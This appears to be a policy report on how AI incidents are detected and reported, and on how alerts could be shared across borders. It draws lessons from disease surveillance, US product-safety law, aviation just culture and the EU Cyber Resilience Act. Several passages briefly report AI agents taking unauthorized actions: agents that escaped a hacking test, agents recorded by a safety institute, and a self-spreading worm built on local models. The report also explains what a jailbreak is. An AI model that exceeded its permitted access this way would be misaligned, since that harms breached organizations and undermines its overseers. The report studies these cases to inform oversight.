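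Aid is harder to adapt to AI. A country with an epidemic needs vaccines, but a home state with a leading AI developer needs little technical help. It may instead need evidence, such as a foreign victim's server logs, and time to fix the problem. Receiving states could offer both. They could also promise that if the home state warns them promptly, they will restrict only the faulty version or the risky use, just as importers restricted poultry from only a single county. A home state caught hiding the fault would lose that protection.

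### Who would expose a silent home state?

Disease surveillance works partly because outbreaks leave evidence that a government does not control. Patients travel, doctors talk, and a laboratory in another country can identify the virus. WHO collects this evidence and asks the government about it. No equivalent office exists for AI, and evidence of AI problems is less reliable.

Victims can expose some incidents, but only if they both notice them and trace them to a model. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems but could not trace it to OpenAI, and nobody in the Australian government noticed the Medicare breach until OpenAI reported it. If, hypothetically, a victim has a 40% chance of noticing an incident and then a 50% chance of tracing it, the chance of exposure is only 20%. In the example above, that chance would have to exceed 50% before disclosure became the better choice.

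A failure is much more likely to be exposed if it has several victims. If the same failure struck five organizations and each independently had that 20% chance of exposing it, there would be about a 67% chance that at least one would. A fault that affects many customers is therefore hard to hide for long, while a single break-in at a small agency could stay secret indefinitely. Victims would be much more likely to expose a failure if AI agents' web traffic carried a mark that identified the developer, and if an international office compared victims' reports.

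Outside researchers are better placed than victims to find faults in public models, because they can repeat a test until they understand the result. Britain's AI Security Institute has recorded agents taking unauthorized actions in its own tests. Open-weight models are the easiest to study, since nobody can cut off the researcher's access. With a hosted model, the company can close an account or change the model before anyone confirms a finding. Independent testers would need guaranteed access and protection from lawsuits to do for AI what foreign laboratories do for disease.

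Unofficial reports would sometimes be wrong. Rumors of disease have led to unwarranted sanctions against countries that lacked the laboratories to disprove them, and a rumor about an AI model could be as hard to disprove without the developer's logs. A rival company or government might even start one. An office that collected such reports would need to ask the developer's home state about them before publishing, as WHO does with reports of disease.

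Victims and outside researchers can do little to expose a dangerous capability in an unreleased model, because the model has not harmed anyone and outsiders cannot test it. The capability would most likely come to light when another developer reached the same level, perhaps within the year, and even then it would be hard to prove that the home state had known. That state would therefore face almost no penalty for staying silent. Most of the people who could reveal the capability sooner work for the company that built the model.

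## Why do companies underreport, and what makes them report?

A company may fail to report a danger because it didn't notice it, judged it to be below the reporting threshold, or knew about it and kept quiet. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to notice the Medicare breach. It told Australia's Institute of Health and Welfare last because it thought its agents' activity there fell below its own threshold for disclosure. Deliberate silence is harder to prove. Boeing kept quiet about the 737 MAX's broken cockpit alert, but it considered the alert not critical to safety, so it may have kept quiet partly because it judged the problem to be below the threshold.

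Each cause needs a different remedy. Larger fines do little if a company doesn't know what its AI agents did, and better monitoring doesn't help when executives have seen the results and decided not to report them. Outsiders struggle to distinguish these causes, and a company that reports late has an incentive to claim it only just found out. Consumer product cases provide rare evidence of what happened inside companies, because American regulators and prosecutors have spent decades establishing what manufacturers knew and when.

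### The American duty to report dangerous products

Under Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act, manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers must tell the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) about a dangerous product within 24 hours of obtaining reportable information, even if no one has been injured. The CPSC says a company that is truly unsure whether it must report may investigate first, but normally for no more than ten working days. After that, the agency presumes that the company knows whatever a diligent investigation would have found. The company must report even if it can't identify a specific defect or its cause, according to Risk Management Magazine's *The Importance of Timely Product Safety Reporting* (2026).

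The ten-day limit mostly prevents a company from delaying its report by deliberating, as an American aircraft manufacturer can. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by August 12. If the product rule had applied, the ten working days would have ended on August 26 and the report would have been due the next day, two weeks before OpenAI sent its email.

The Act also makes ignorance a weaker excuse, because a company can face penalties based on what a reasonable person exercising due care would have known, not just what it actually knew.

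In return, the CPSC generally keeps a report confidential unless the company agrees to publication, settles, or faces a formal complaint, or the agency finds that public safety requires disclosure. The agency advises companies, "when in doubt, report", and many reports lead to no corrective action.

### What Peloton and Gree knew

Peloton, an American maker of exercise equipment, began receiving reports in December 2018 that its Tread+ treadmill was pulling people and objects under its rear, but it did not report the hazard until March 2021. By then it knew of more than 150 incidents, including 13 injuries and the death of a child, according to CPSC's *Peloton Agrees to Pay $19 Million Civil Penalty* (2023). The agency also alleged that, years earlier, Peloton had moved a warning label to the rear of the machine and evaluated a design change to stop people getting trapped, according to Arnold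 & Porter's *CPSC's Civil Penalty Settlement With Peloton* (2023).

Peloton at first refused to recall the treadmill even after the child's death, according to a statement by the campaign group Kids In Danger, *Peloton Fined $19 Million After Child Death from Tread+* (2023). It recalled the machine in May 2021, after the CPSC issued a public warning. Peloton's staff and delivery firms then distributed 38 of the recalled machines. The company paid a civil penalty of $19,065,000 for both the late report and those deliveries.

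The case of Gree, a Chinese appliance manufacturer, is clearer because the company admitted the main facts, which the Justice Department set out in *Gree Appliance Companies Charged with Failure to Report Dangerous Dehumidifiers*. In September 2012, employees including senior executives learned that Gree's dehumidifiers could overheat and catch fire, and that customers had reported fires. They knew about the duty to report, but Gree's American subsidiary kept selling the machines for at least six more months. The companies waited about six months to report the fires and about nine to report the defects, and the recall came almost a year after they learned of the danger.

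Gree paid a $15.45 million civil penalty in 2016. In 2021 it agreed to pay a total of $91 million, including that penalty, to resolve the first criminal case against companies under the Consumer Product Safety Act. In June 2025 a judge sentenced two executives of its American subsidiary to 38 and 40 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Two Corporate Executives Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report*. Gree's recalled dehumidifiers were linked to more than 450 reported fires.

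Gree had also changed the design to fix the problem without telling the agency, according to CPSC's *Gree Agrees to Pay Record $15.45 Million Civil Penalty* (2016). Companies made quiet redesigns in many of these cases, which is good evidence against a claim of ignorance, since engineers rarely fix a fault they don't know about. The closest equivalent in AI would be a record of changes to a model's safeguards. If a developer had blocked a behavior in May but not reported it until September, an investigator could use that record to find the delay and would want to know the reason for it.

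### Have penalties changed behavior?

The early record of reporting was poor. *Hazardous Waits* (Lincoln, 2008), a study for the advocacy group Public Citizen, examined 46 cases since 2002 in which companies had paid penalties for reporting late. They had waited an average of 993 days. The average fine was $452,000, and the maximum for a related series of violations was about $1.8 million, while a recall could easily cost tens of millions. Delay also made the recall cheaper, because fewer of the products were still in use by then.

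Congress raised the maximum in 2008, and it now stands at $17.15 million for a related series. Companies face the same choice as a government with an outbreak, between the cost of disclosing and the risk of being caught, and this suggests which of them the higher maximum should influence. With *R* for the cost of a recall, *F* for the fine and *q* for the chance of discovery, a company that would pay both *R* and *F* if caught does best to report promptly when

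*q* > *R* / (*R* + *F*).

If a recall costs $5 million, the maximum fine makes prompt reporting worthwhile once the chance of discovery exceeds 23%. If the recall costs $50 million, the chance has to exceed 74%. California's SB 53 limits fines to $1 million per violation, so if withdrawing an AI model cost its developer $50 million, the threshold would be 98%. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, or $1.5 billion for a developer with a turnover of $50 billion, which would lower the threshold for the same withdrawal to about 3%. These thresholds don't account for lawsuits, prison or the loss of customers' trust, all of which can be worse than a fine.

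Some companies kept reporting late after paying penalties. Johnson Health Tech, a Taiwanese maker of fitness equipment, shared a $500,000 penalty with its American importer in the early 2000s over treadmills that sped up by themselves. Lincoln found that Johnson had made three design changes before submitting a full report. Johnson paid another $3 million in 2015 over other machines. In August 2026 one of its American subsidiaries agreed to pay $16.875 million, again over treadmills that changed speed unexpectedly. The subsidiary had received at least 874 reports, 71 of them involving injuries, and had changed production twice, according to CPSC's *Johnson Health Tech Trading Agrees to Pay $16.875 Million Civil Penalty* (2026).

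The US government is also suing the toolmaker Stanley Black & Decker, which settled earlier claims of late reporting in 1986, 1991, 1999, 2011 and 2015. The new complaint, described in Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Files Complaint Against Stanley Black & Decker* (2026), alleges that the company reported a tool that was breaking in users' hands only after it learned that a retailer had told the CPSC about an injury. The allegations are unproven. If they are true, the company reported because the retailer had a separate duty to report, and five earlier settlements had not been enough. For AI, this is a reason to require reports from businesses that build models into their products as well as from developers.

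These cases can't show how many companies report on time because they fear a fine, since a prompt report produces no penalty case. They show that fines often fail with repeat offenders, and the regulator seems to agree. Feldman (2026) wrote in *Statement of Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman on $16.875 Million Civil Penalty* that the CPSC now seeks compliance monitors where "monetary penalties alone are insufficient". Johnson must create a permanent product-safety position, audit itself every year and send the agency sworn reports for three years. Prison probably frightens executives more than a fine that shareholders pay, but the Gree sentences are too recent to have had a measurable effect.

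The chance of discovery matters at least as much as the size of the penalty. The CPSC has said that it will review every recall for late reporting, according to LexBlog's *Second Up to Bat at ICPHSO and Swinging Hard* (2026), but these reviews miss companies that never recall anything. The agency is also shrinking. It asked for 459 full-time staff for the 2026 fiscal year, compared with about 545 in 2024, and had only one of its five commissioners in April 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls and Recent Enforcement Actions* (2026).

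### Just culture and confidential reports

Aviation puts more effort into making it safe to admit a mistake. EU Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and other staff to report listed types of occurrence within 72 hours, and gives their organization another 72 hours to inform the authority. The organization must then analyze the occurrence and, if it finds a safety risk, send the authority preliminary results within 30 days and, in principle, final results within three months. Staff can report other concerns through a voluntary channel.

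The regulation supports these duties with a principle called "just culture". Front-line staff should not be punished for actions or decisions that match their training and experience, but they can be punished for gross negligence, willful violations and destructive acts. Employers may not use a report to harm the employee who made it. Authorities generally may not bring proceedings over an unintentional breach they know about only from a report, although national criminal law still applies.

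The United States has a separate confidential system for voluntary reports, the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA asked NASA, the space agency, to run it from 1976 because it recognized that its own enforcement role would make people less likely to trust the program, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. NASA removes names before sharing anything. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and files a report within ten days, the FAA may still record the violation but normally won't fine the pilot or suspend the license. This waiver does not cover crimes, accidents, deliberate violations or pilots with another violation in the previous five years.

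NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month through the system, over two and a half times the monthly average since 1976, and the total exceeds 2.3 million. NASA does not verify the reports, so their quality is mixed, but they may be more complete than reports to an enforcement agency would be. The Air Charter Safety Foundation believes that crews disclose more about their own errors when a report can't lead to punishment, though it has an obvious interest in believing this because it runs a similar program for charter flights.

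### Why more reports need not mean less safety

The number of reports equals usage times the failure rate times the share of failures that users report, so reports can rise even as failures fall. Suppose people give an AI agent ten million tasks a year. In the first year it fails seriously on 200 of them, and users report 10% of those failures, which makes 20 reports. In the second year it fails seriously on only 100, but a new reporting channel raises the share reported to 60%, so the number of reports triples to 60.

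A fall in reports is just as ambiguous. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's program received fewer reports in 2025. The foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* treats the drop as an encouraging sign of better safety, though the foundation promised to check that "reporting fatigue" was not the cause. In its mid-year review for 2026, the foundation concluded that its data can show where risk is concentrated but not how much the risk has changed.

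Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AI Incident Database, a volunteer project built on news stories, for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The matching entries for 2024 described two harmful cases, while those for 2025 described between about 10,000 and 110,000. There were only 12 entries for 2025, but one drew on a statement by OpenAI about its own users, and a single entry of that kind can represent thousands of people. The increase therefore doesn't show that chatbots became thousands of times more dangerous.

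One recommendation is to estimate use and harm separately, then compare the trends. If a regulator ranked developers by their number of reports, the most honest developer would look the worst, and the others would learn to report less.

### Estimating what nobody reported

Researchers can sometimes estimate how many incidents are missing by checking how much two incomplete lists overlap. This method, capture-recapture, comes from ecology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, an ecologist marks some, releases them, and later checks what share of a second catch is marked.

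Suppose a government agency's list contains 40 AI incidents and a newspaper's contains 30, with 12 on both. The agency's list therefore includes 12 of the newspaper's 30, or 40%. If the agency also found 40% of all incidents, the total must be 40/0.4, or 100. The general formula is

*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the lists and *m* is the overlap. Here that gives 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. The two lists together contain 58 different incidents, so an estimated 42 are on neither. With numbers this small, the estimate is rough even if every assumption holds, and a standard 95% range runs from about 65 to 130.

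The main assumption is independence, meaning that being on one list makes an incident neither more nor less likely to be on the other. This assumption probably fails for AI, because the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both rely on news reports, which are more likely to cover sudden, dramatic events described in English. Suppose the 100 incidents in the example are the conspicuous ones, and another 200 are unnoticed in companies' logs and could not appear on either list. The formula would still give 100, a third of the true total of 300.

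The formula can also overestimate the total. An American company doesn't have to report a product hazard if it knows that another company has already adequately informed the CPSC. A similar rule for AI would raise the estimate by reducing the overlap between developers' reports and their customers' reports. The estimate would also be too high if researchers failed to recognize that two entries describe the same incident. If they missed four of the 12 matches, it would rise to 150.

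Lists compiled in very different ways would work better, such as developers' reports and break-ins that victims found in their own server logs. An audit could be better still, because it would not require assuming that two lists were independent. If inspectors examined a random sample of a developer's agent runs and found 20 reportable incidents, five of which the developer had reported, they could estimate its reporting rate at roughly 25%. But they would need access to the logs and a way to recognize an incident, and they would miss anything the logs did not record.

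### How the AI incidents of 2026 came to light

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara for the research institute GovAI, finds that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, breached companies and government evaluators. In Google's case, a newspaper's question prompted the disclosure. Several jurisdictions already required reports, so the brief concludes that the current rules have important gaps.

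After the Hugging Face breach, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026). Outsiders can't yet tell how much of this underreporting came from firms failing to detect incidents and how much from failing to disclose incidents they knew about. OpenAI's records point to poor detection followed by a slow decision. Other firms found their own cases quickly, which suggests that many already had the evidence but had not looked.

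Companies have since become more open. GovAI says voluntary investigations, such as the one into the Hugging Face breach, produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited. A company that writes its own account also chooses which incidents to describe, so it can publish several detailed reports and still leave many incidents out.

OpenAI's experience in Europe could also discourage other developers from reporting. It submitted a report that it may not have been required to file, and that report led to an investigation. The AI Office may well have been right to want more detail, but another developer could reasonably conclude that filing a vague report is riskier than filing none, at least while the law is unclear about when a report is required.

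Since 2025, an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has let developers warn one another more discreetly about exploitable flaws, threats such as unauthorized access to models, and worrying capabilities. *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (Future of Life Institute, November 2025) found the details of its use unclear. Even if members used it often, governments would learn of a warning only if a member chose to tell them.

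### What GovAI recommends

The GovAI brief makes seven recommendations. Two would help people notice incidents by making it easier to trace an AI agent to its developer and by specifying which data developers must preserve. Two would extend reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. To encourage candor, the brief proposes piloting "safe harbors", which protect companies that report early and honestly. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases and a requirement that developers plan how to fix failures. Officials would check that they did and share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

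*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, warns that broad or ambiguous reporting duties can discourage participation or overwhelm authorities with poor data. It proposes limiting mandatory reports at first to narrowly defined, severe events and leaving lesser harms to voluntary reporting. But in American healthcare, voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare, according to Dixon and Frase's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024).

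The events of 2026 support GovAI's position on internal use, because a duty to report only severe harm from released products would have missed both the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches. The choice is less clear for near misses, because they could produce so many reports.

### Separating a report from liability

A company's lawyers may advise silence even when its engineers want to warn people, because a report can become evidence in a lawsuit. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the policy institute IAPS, proposes protecting developers from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting system. For voluntary schemes, it also suggests a bond that developers pay in advance and get back in stages as long as they participate in good faith.

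Confidentiality alone is probably not enough to make companies report promptly. The CPSC must keep most reports secret, yet the companies in Lincoln's study still waited almost three years on average to report. Secrecy also delayed public warnings, which the agency issued at least another 209 days later on average. Lincoln wanted Congress to let the CPSC disclose hazards at once. Nancy Nord, then the agency's acting chairman, opposed this because companies might report less. Neither side had an experiment to settle whether they would.

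One objection to a safe harbor is that it could shield negligence. If reporting gave companies immunity, the most reckless would benefit most. A developer could run dangerous tests carelessly, report every break-in within a day and escape the consequences, while the victims paid for the repairs.

One reply is to protect the report and leave the event open to investigation. The authorities could not punish a developer using its own report, but a victim could still sue using server logs and other evidence. Another reply is to copy aviation's exclusions for gross negligence, deliberate violations and repeat offenses. IAPS would also pair the safe harbor with sanctions for companies that negligently or deliberately file false or incomplete reports.

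These replies answer much of the objection, but aviation's line between an accident and a deliberate act is harder to draw for a company. A pilot can drift off altitude by mistake in a few seconds. In OpenAI's hacking test, the agents' escape was unintended, but switching off some of their safeguards was deliberate. A safe harbor would need to specify which of these determines whether a developer is protected, perhaps by covering only developers that met a minimum standard of containment.

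Protection from penalties would also need to apply abroad. The US government could promise not to fine an American developer for what it reports, but that promise would not bind an Australian regulator or a French court. If an alert sent to thirty countries could lead to thirty investigations, the company would have a strong reason not to file the report that prompts the alert. Countries receiving an alert could agree to use its contents only as a warning and to gather their own evidence before penalizing anyone.

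### Whistleblowers and outside discovery

Employees are most likely to know when a company is deliberately not reporting a problem. US product law forbids employers to retaliate against workers who report violations to the company, the federal government or a state attorney general. California's SB 53 gives similar protection to employees who manage the most serious risks, if they reasonably believe that the company is breaking the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had recommended whistleblower protections to the state a few months earlier.

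Neither law lists foreign governments among the protected recipients of a report, which leaves a gap for cross-border alerts. An OpenAI engineer who learned of the Medicare breach in August 2026 and wrote directly to the Australian government would have warned the people who most needed to know, but that government would not have been a listed recipient. Even a letter to California officials might not have been protected, because the breach may not have broken the state's reporting rules or threatened a catastrophe.

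Outside researchers need protection too, and Bommasani and colleagues recommend safe harbors for independent evaluators. Users have less to fear but rarely know where to report a problem. Since 2011, American consumers have been able to report dangerous products on a public government website, which gives the CPSC a source of reports that manufacturers don't control. Most people who see an AI agent misbehave can complain only to the company that made it.

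Outsiders may be the only people who notice problems with open-weight models, so Matias and Zhang recommend extending reporting to everyone in the supply chain. They also want reporting to be less burdensome, because they think New York's RAISE Act gives some of those involved a reason not to report.

In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that copies itself between devices. This one also changed its strategy as it spread. Unlike the researchers, criminals who built such a worm would not publish their work, so the first report would have to come from someone whose computer it had infected.

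## What should an alert say, who may read it, and what can recipients do?

Once a company, an employee or a victim reveals a danger, an official has to decide what to tell other countries. The older warning systems differ in how much an alert includes, who may see it and whether it tells recipients what to do. With AI, a good description of the danger can also serve as instructions for causing it, a problem the older systems seldom face.

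### What the older notices contain

| | Safety Gate notification | IHR notification | Airworthiness directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is affected | Product, brand and model, with batch number and photographs if available | The disease or event, with case definitions and numbers of cases and deaths | Aircraft type, often narrowed by serial or part number |
| Why it is dangerous | Type of risk, test results, known accidents | Source of the risk, laboratory results, conditions affecting spread | The unsafe condition |
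| What the sender has done | Measures on its own market | Health measures on its own territory | Usually little, since the work is still to come |
| What the recipient must do | Look for the product and choose its own measures | Nothing specific | A stated inspection, repair or restriction |
| Deadline for the fix | None | None | A date, or a number of flights or hours |

Only the aviation directive specifies the affected units, the fix and the deadline together. EASA's A320 order, for example, covered flight-control computers with software version L104, so a mechanic could check the version to see whether the order applied.

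A Safety Gate notification can identify a product just as exactly, down to the batch. But it lists the measures the sender has taken at home, and each recipient still has to choose its own. An IHR notification is meant to help WHO assess an event, so it also covers any difficulties the country faces and the help it needs. WHO advises other countries later.

A directive can be so precise partly because someone has usually found a remedy before the authority writes it. Nobody could have written one about the pneumonia in Wuhan on December 31, 2019, because no remedy was known. The first alert about an AI failure will often resemble an IHR notification for the same reason. The sender can still request something definite, such as a search of server logs between two dates.

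The EU's General Product Safety Regulation requires recall notices to tell consumers to stop using the product immediately, and it forbids expressions that play down the risk, such as "voluntary" and "precautionary". The early reassurance about credentials in OpenAI's email to Australia would not have fitted well with such a rule.

### Who may read them

WHO runs a password-protected Event Information Site for national focal points and publishes Disease Outbreak News for everyone. Governments can use the restricted site to prepare while WHO is still barred from publishing a country's notification. Article 11 of the International Health Regulations allows WHO to publish earlier if the news is already circulating and people need reliable information.

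Safety Gate similarly lets national authorities see test reports, risk assessments and the names of traders in the supply chain, while its public website shows the product, the risk and the measures taken. Airworthiness directives are public because every operator and mechanic may need them.

The restricted parts of these systems mainly protect countries' economies, business secrets and unfinished investigations. Cybersecurity teams more often have to keep information from potential attackers, and they have developed labels that show who may receive it. Under the Traffic Light Protocol, information marked red is for named recipients only. Amber information may go to the recipient's organization and to clients who need it, green to a wider professional community, and clear to anyone.

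A companion scheme, the Permissible Actions Protocol, limits what recipients may do with the information. At the strictest level, they may search their own records but may not do anything an attacker could notice, such as blocking an address. This level would suit an alert about criminals who are using an AI model and would change their methods if they knew somebody was watching.

A site open only to governments would be too narrow for AI. Many of the exposed banks, hospitals and water plants are private, and officials can't search their logs. A contact point would need permission to pass the restricted part of an alert to the organizations that must act on it, much as the amber label allows.

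### When a precise warning helps an attacker

An alert about an AI model can help readers cause the harm it warns of, unlike a warning to parents that a toy's eye comes off. A jailbreak, which is a way of getting past an AI model's safeguards, may be only a few sentences long, so anyone who reads it in an alert has the whole attack. A description of a dangerous capability is harder to use, but readers still learn what to try and that it is worth trying.

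Protective advice also reveals information that attackers can use. If an alert tells water plants to disconnect one brand of controller, attackers learn which brand to study. Even a fix can reveal a flaw, since a skilled attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed.

An alert has to include some useful detail. A warning that "AI may threaten critical infrastructure" would be safe to publish but too vague for engineers to act on.

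The Frontier Model Forum sorts the warnings its members share into vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern, according to NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). These categories could help determine who may read a warning. Sharing the details of a vulnerability can often wait until it is fixed. Signs of a threat, such as the network addresses attackers use, are useful only if they reach the people who can look for them. For a capability, other governments mostly need to know what the model can do and under what test conditions, not the method used to elicit it.

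Companies also want secrecy because they fear lawsuits, and Hoefer points out that a candid incident report may record what engineers knew and when. An alert can usually leave that history out, because a hospital doesn't need it to protect itself. But fear of lawsuits is a poor reason to leave out the version number or the signs of a break-in.

### The Cyber Resilience Act's three notices

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is the closest working test of collecting such details before anyone has fixed the problem. It applies to makers of hardware and software sold in the EU. Whether it covers hosted AI is uncertain, because it includes remote processing that a product such as a phone app depends on, but generally not stand-alone cloud services.

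Since September 11, 2026, makers have had to report severe security incidents and "actively exploited" vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that reliable evidence shows a malicious actor has used. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, opened a reporting platform the same day, according to Markovic (2026), *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*. The deadlines below come from ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and the required contents come from the August version of that document.

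| Notice about an exploited flaw | Deadline | Required contents |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the maker becomes aware | Maker, product and title, plus the EU countries where the product is available, if known |
| Notification | 72 hours after the maker becomes aware | General nature of the flaw and the attack, measures taken, measures users can take |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or other mitigation is available | Full description, severity, impact and details of the update, plus the attacker's identity if known |

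The early warning doesn't need a complete analysis, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. The maker must also inform affected users in proportion to the risk, though not necessarily through a public announcement. The full description of a flaw isn't due until some remedy exists, but the final report on a severe incident is due a month after the 72-hour notification, even if no one has fixed the cause.

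The maker files each notice once, normally with the computer security team of the EU country where it makes its main decisions about product security. That team forwards the notice to its counterparts wherever the product is available, and ENISA normally receives a copy immediately.

### When a country may hold a notice back

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) lets the first national team delay forwarding a notice if the security risks of spreading it outweigh the benefits and handling labels wouldn't be enough to contain them. At least one of these conditions must also apply:

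- The maker expects to provide a fix or guidance for users within 72 hours. If it misses that date, the team must forward the notice.
- The notice contains enough detail for somebody to build an attack. The team may then wait until a fix or guidance is available.
- The team can immediately give other countries enough information to protect themselves, and send the rest once a fix or guidance is available.
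- The team is acting as a go-between for a researcher and a maker who haven't yet agreed to disclose the flaw.

A team may also withhold a notice from a particular country if it has good reason to doubt that the country can keep the notice confidential, for example after a break-in there. If attackers have compromised the platform, the team may stop using it.

These delays leave a record, because the team must immediately tell ENISA that it is delaying a notice, why, and when it intends to forward it. In rarer cases the maker can withhold most of the 72-hour notification from ENISA as well, but the agency still learns that a notice exists, the type of product and attack involved, and that the maker has cited security grounds. Anthropic and the US government were not required to leave such a record when they decided which countries to brief about Claude Mythos Preview.

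Sharing part of a notice is the most useful option for AI. Waiting for a fix makes sense when a developer can repair a hosted model within days. But an open-weight model may never be completely fixed, so a delay that lasts until a fix exists could be indefinite. The regulation partly avoids this problem by accepting user guidance as a remedy. An AI agreement could also set a date by which the home state must either send the withheld details or give a new justification for withholding them.

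### Would governments become a target?

In October 2023, while EU institutions were still negotiating the Act, more than 50 security specialists published an open letter opposing early reports of unfixed flaws. They argued that dozens of government agencies would gain access to a running list of vulnerable software, which criminals could steal and governments could use for spying. The independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu also warns that such information could become "a shopping list for attackers". The signatories wanted the duty to report to start only once a fix was available.

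This objection is stronger when more offices receive the alert, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the 27 national teams and ENISA has a 1% chance of a serious leak in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of the 28 leaks is 1 − 0.99²⁸, or about 25%. With one office in each of the 196 countries bound by the IHR, it would be about 86%.

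But a leak harms people mainly while the flaw is unfixed. If a maker fixes a flaw in two weeks, the chance that one of the 28 offices leaks it before then is only about 1%. If nobody can fix it for five years, the chance rises to about 75%. So the objection is fairly weak for software that makers repair quickly, and much stronger for a lasting weakness in an open-weight model.

The final law addresses some of the letter's concerns. Early notices can omit most technical details, and the reporting duty covers only flaws that a malicious actor has already exploited, so at least one attacker knows about them anyway. But even a list of products under attack would interest a spy agency. Keeping details off the platform protects against such an agency better than a promise not to misuse them.

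### The Act's first months

The day before the duty began, German industry association Bitkom's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reported that only three in ten companies were ready.

The platform was also unfinished. Markovic notes that makers had to type each notice into an English-only web form. The platform didn't accept voluntary reports, including reports of near misses. By mid-October, ENISA was warning that the 72-hour counter ran for 48 hours from the early warning. A maker that sent its early warning after six hours would see a deadline at hour 54, and the platform could mark its next notice as overdue 18 hours too soon. ENISA had also added instructions for cancelling notices sent by mistake. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* records an upgrade on October 20.

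In an emergency, manual forwarding and platform outages could both delay warnings. According to ADVISORI's *The CRA Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*, a national team has to forward each notice to other countries by hand, so a report due within 24 hours then waits in a queue before it reaches the people it is meant to warn. During an outage, ENISA tells manufacturers to wait and file later, though they may contact their national team directly if the matter is urgent. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* lists an emergency email address, but the agency accepts reports there only after ENISA has officially declared the platform offline. An AI alert system would need a backup channel that works before anyone has diagnosed the fault.

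heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reported on December 1 that the German government's first assessment found reporting was working, but that there were still problems with testing bodies and capacity. ENISA's first report on trends isn't due until September 2028. The first months therefore show that companies can file notices under such a law, but not yet whether the notices help other countries stop attacks.

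### What recipients do with an alert

The NIST workshop slides warn against treating a duty to report as a substitute for the ability to respond. Safety Gate has some of the best figures on how recipients respond to alerts. In 2025, its members sent 4,671 alerts, up 13% from the year before, and recorded 5,794 follow-up actions, up 35% (European Commission, *Commission's 2025 Safety Gate Report shows increased action against dangerous products*, 2026). Follow-up actions include withdrawing a product from sale, stopping it at the border, ordering a marketplace to delete a listing and recalling goods from consumers.

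That is about 1.2 follow-up actions per alert, although each alert goes to 29 other countries. If all 29 had acted on every alert, there would have been about 135,000 actions. The real shortfall is smaller because many products are never sold in most of those countries, but the figures don't show how many authorities searched and found nothing. An AI alert system should record those searches too, because it is useful to know that a recipient looked for signs of a break-in and found none.

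The record number of alerts is also weak evidence of whether products became more dangerous. Cosmetics made up 36% of alerts, and almost eight in ten of those concerned BMCHA, a banned fragrance, so this one ingredient accounted for more than a quarter of all alerts.

Products often stay on sale after an alert. The Commission's web crawler scanned over 1.6 million websites in 2025 and found more than 20,800 products already listed in Safety Gate. Getting products back from people's homes is even harder. At a 2017 workshop, the US product safety agency (CPSC) said that about 6% of recalled products in consumers' hands had been returned, repaired or otherwise corrected. The overall rate was about 65%, because manufacturers and shops can easily pull their own stock. The remaining danger was somewhat smaller than one would infer from the 6% rate, since people had already thrown some of those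 products away.

This is partly because the seller often doesn't know who bought a toaster. The developer of a hosted AI model can usually contact its own customers, but not the people who use products those customers have built on the model.

### Why airlines obey directives

Airlines comply with directives much more reliably, because flying without the required work is illegal. In the United States, each flight that breaks a directive is a separate violation. Operators must keep records of which directives apply to each aircraft and how they complied, so inspectors can check. An airline may propose another way to make an aircraft safe, but it needs the authority's approval before using it.

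Even so, enforcement is imperfect. In 2008, the FAA proposed a $10.2 million penalty for Southwest Airlines, which had flown 46 aircraft on almost 60,000 flights without the crack inspections that a directive required. The airline had kept flying them after noticing the lapse. It found cracks in six of them and settled for $7.5 million in 2009.

British hospitals had no comparable system before the WannaCry attack of May 2017. Microsoft had released a fix for the Windows flaw two months earlier, and the health service's digital agency had sent alerts in March and April telling local organizations to install it. The National Audit Office later found that the health department had no formal way to check whether they had done so. The attack disrupted hospitals across England even though the alerts were accurate and early.

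An AI alert from abroad would be more like the hospital alerts than a directive unless the receiving state gave it legal force. The state could order its own ministries to act within two days and ask banking or energy regulators to order the companies they supervise to do the same. It would also need replies to identify the organizations that had not acted.

### What a receiving state can do about a hosted model

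| Measure | Who can take it | What it doesn't solve |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict risky uses, such as giving agents access to patient records | The receiving state, most easily for its own agencies | Uses that officials don't know about |
| Roll back to an earlier version | The developer, or customers if it lets them choose a version | Harm already done, and faults in the older version |
| Block the service | The receiving state, with help from the developer, app stores or internet providers | Access through other companies' products, and agents run from abroad |
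| Protect exposed systems | The organizations that run them | Systems that nobody has identified as exposed |

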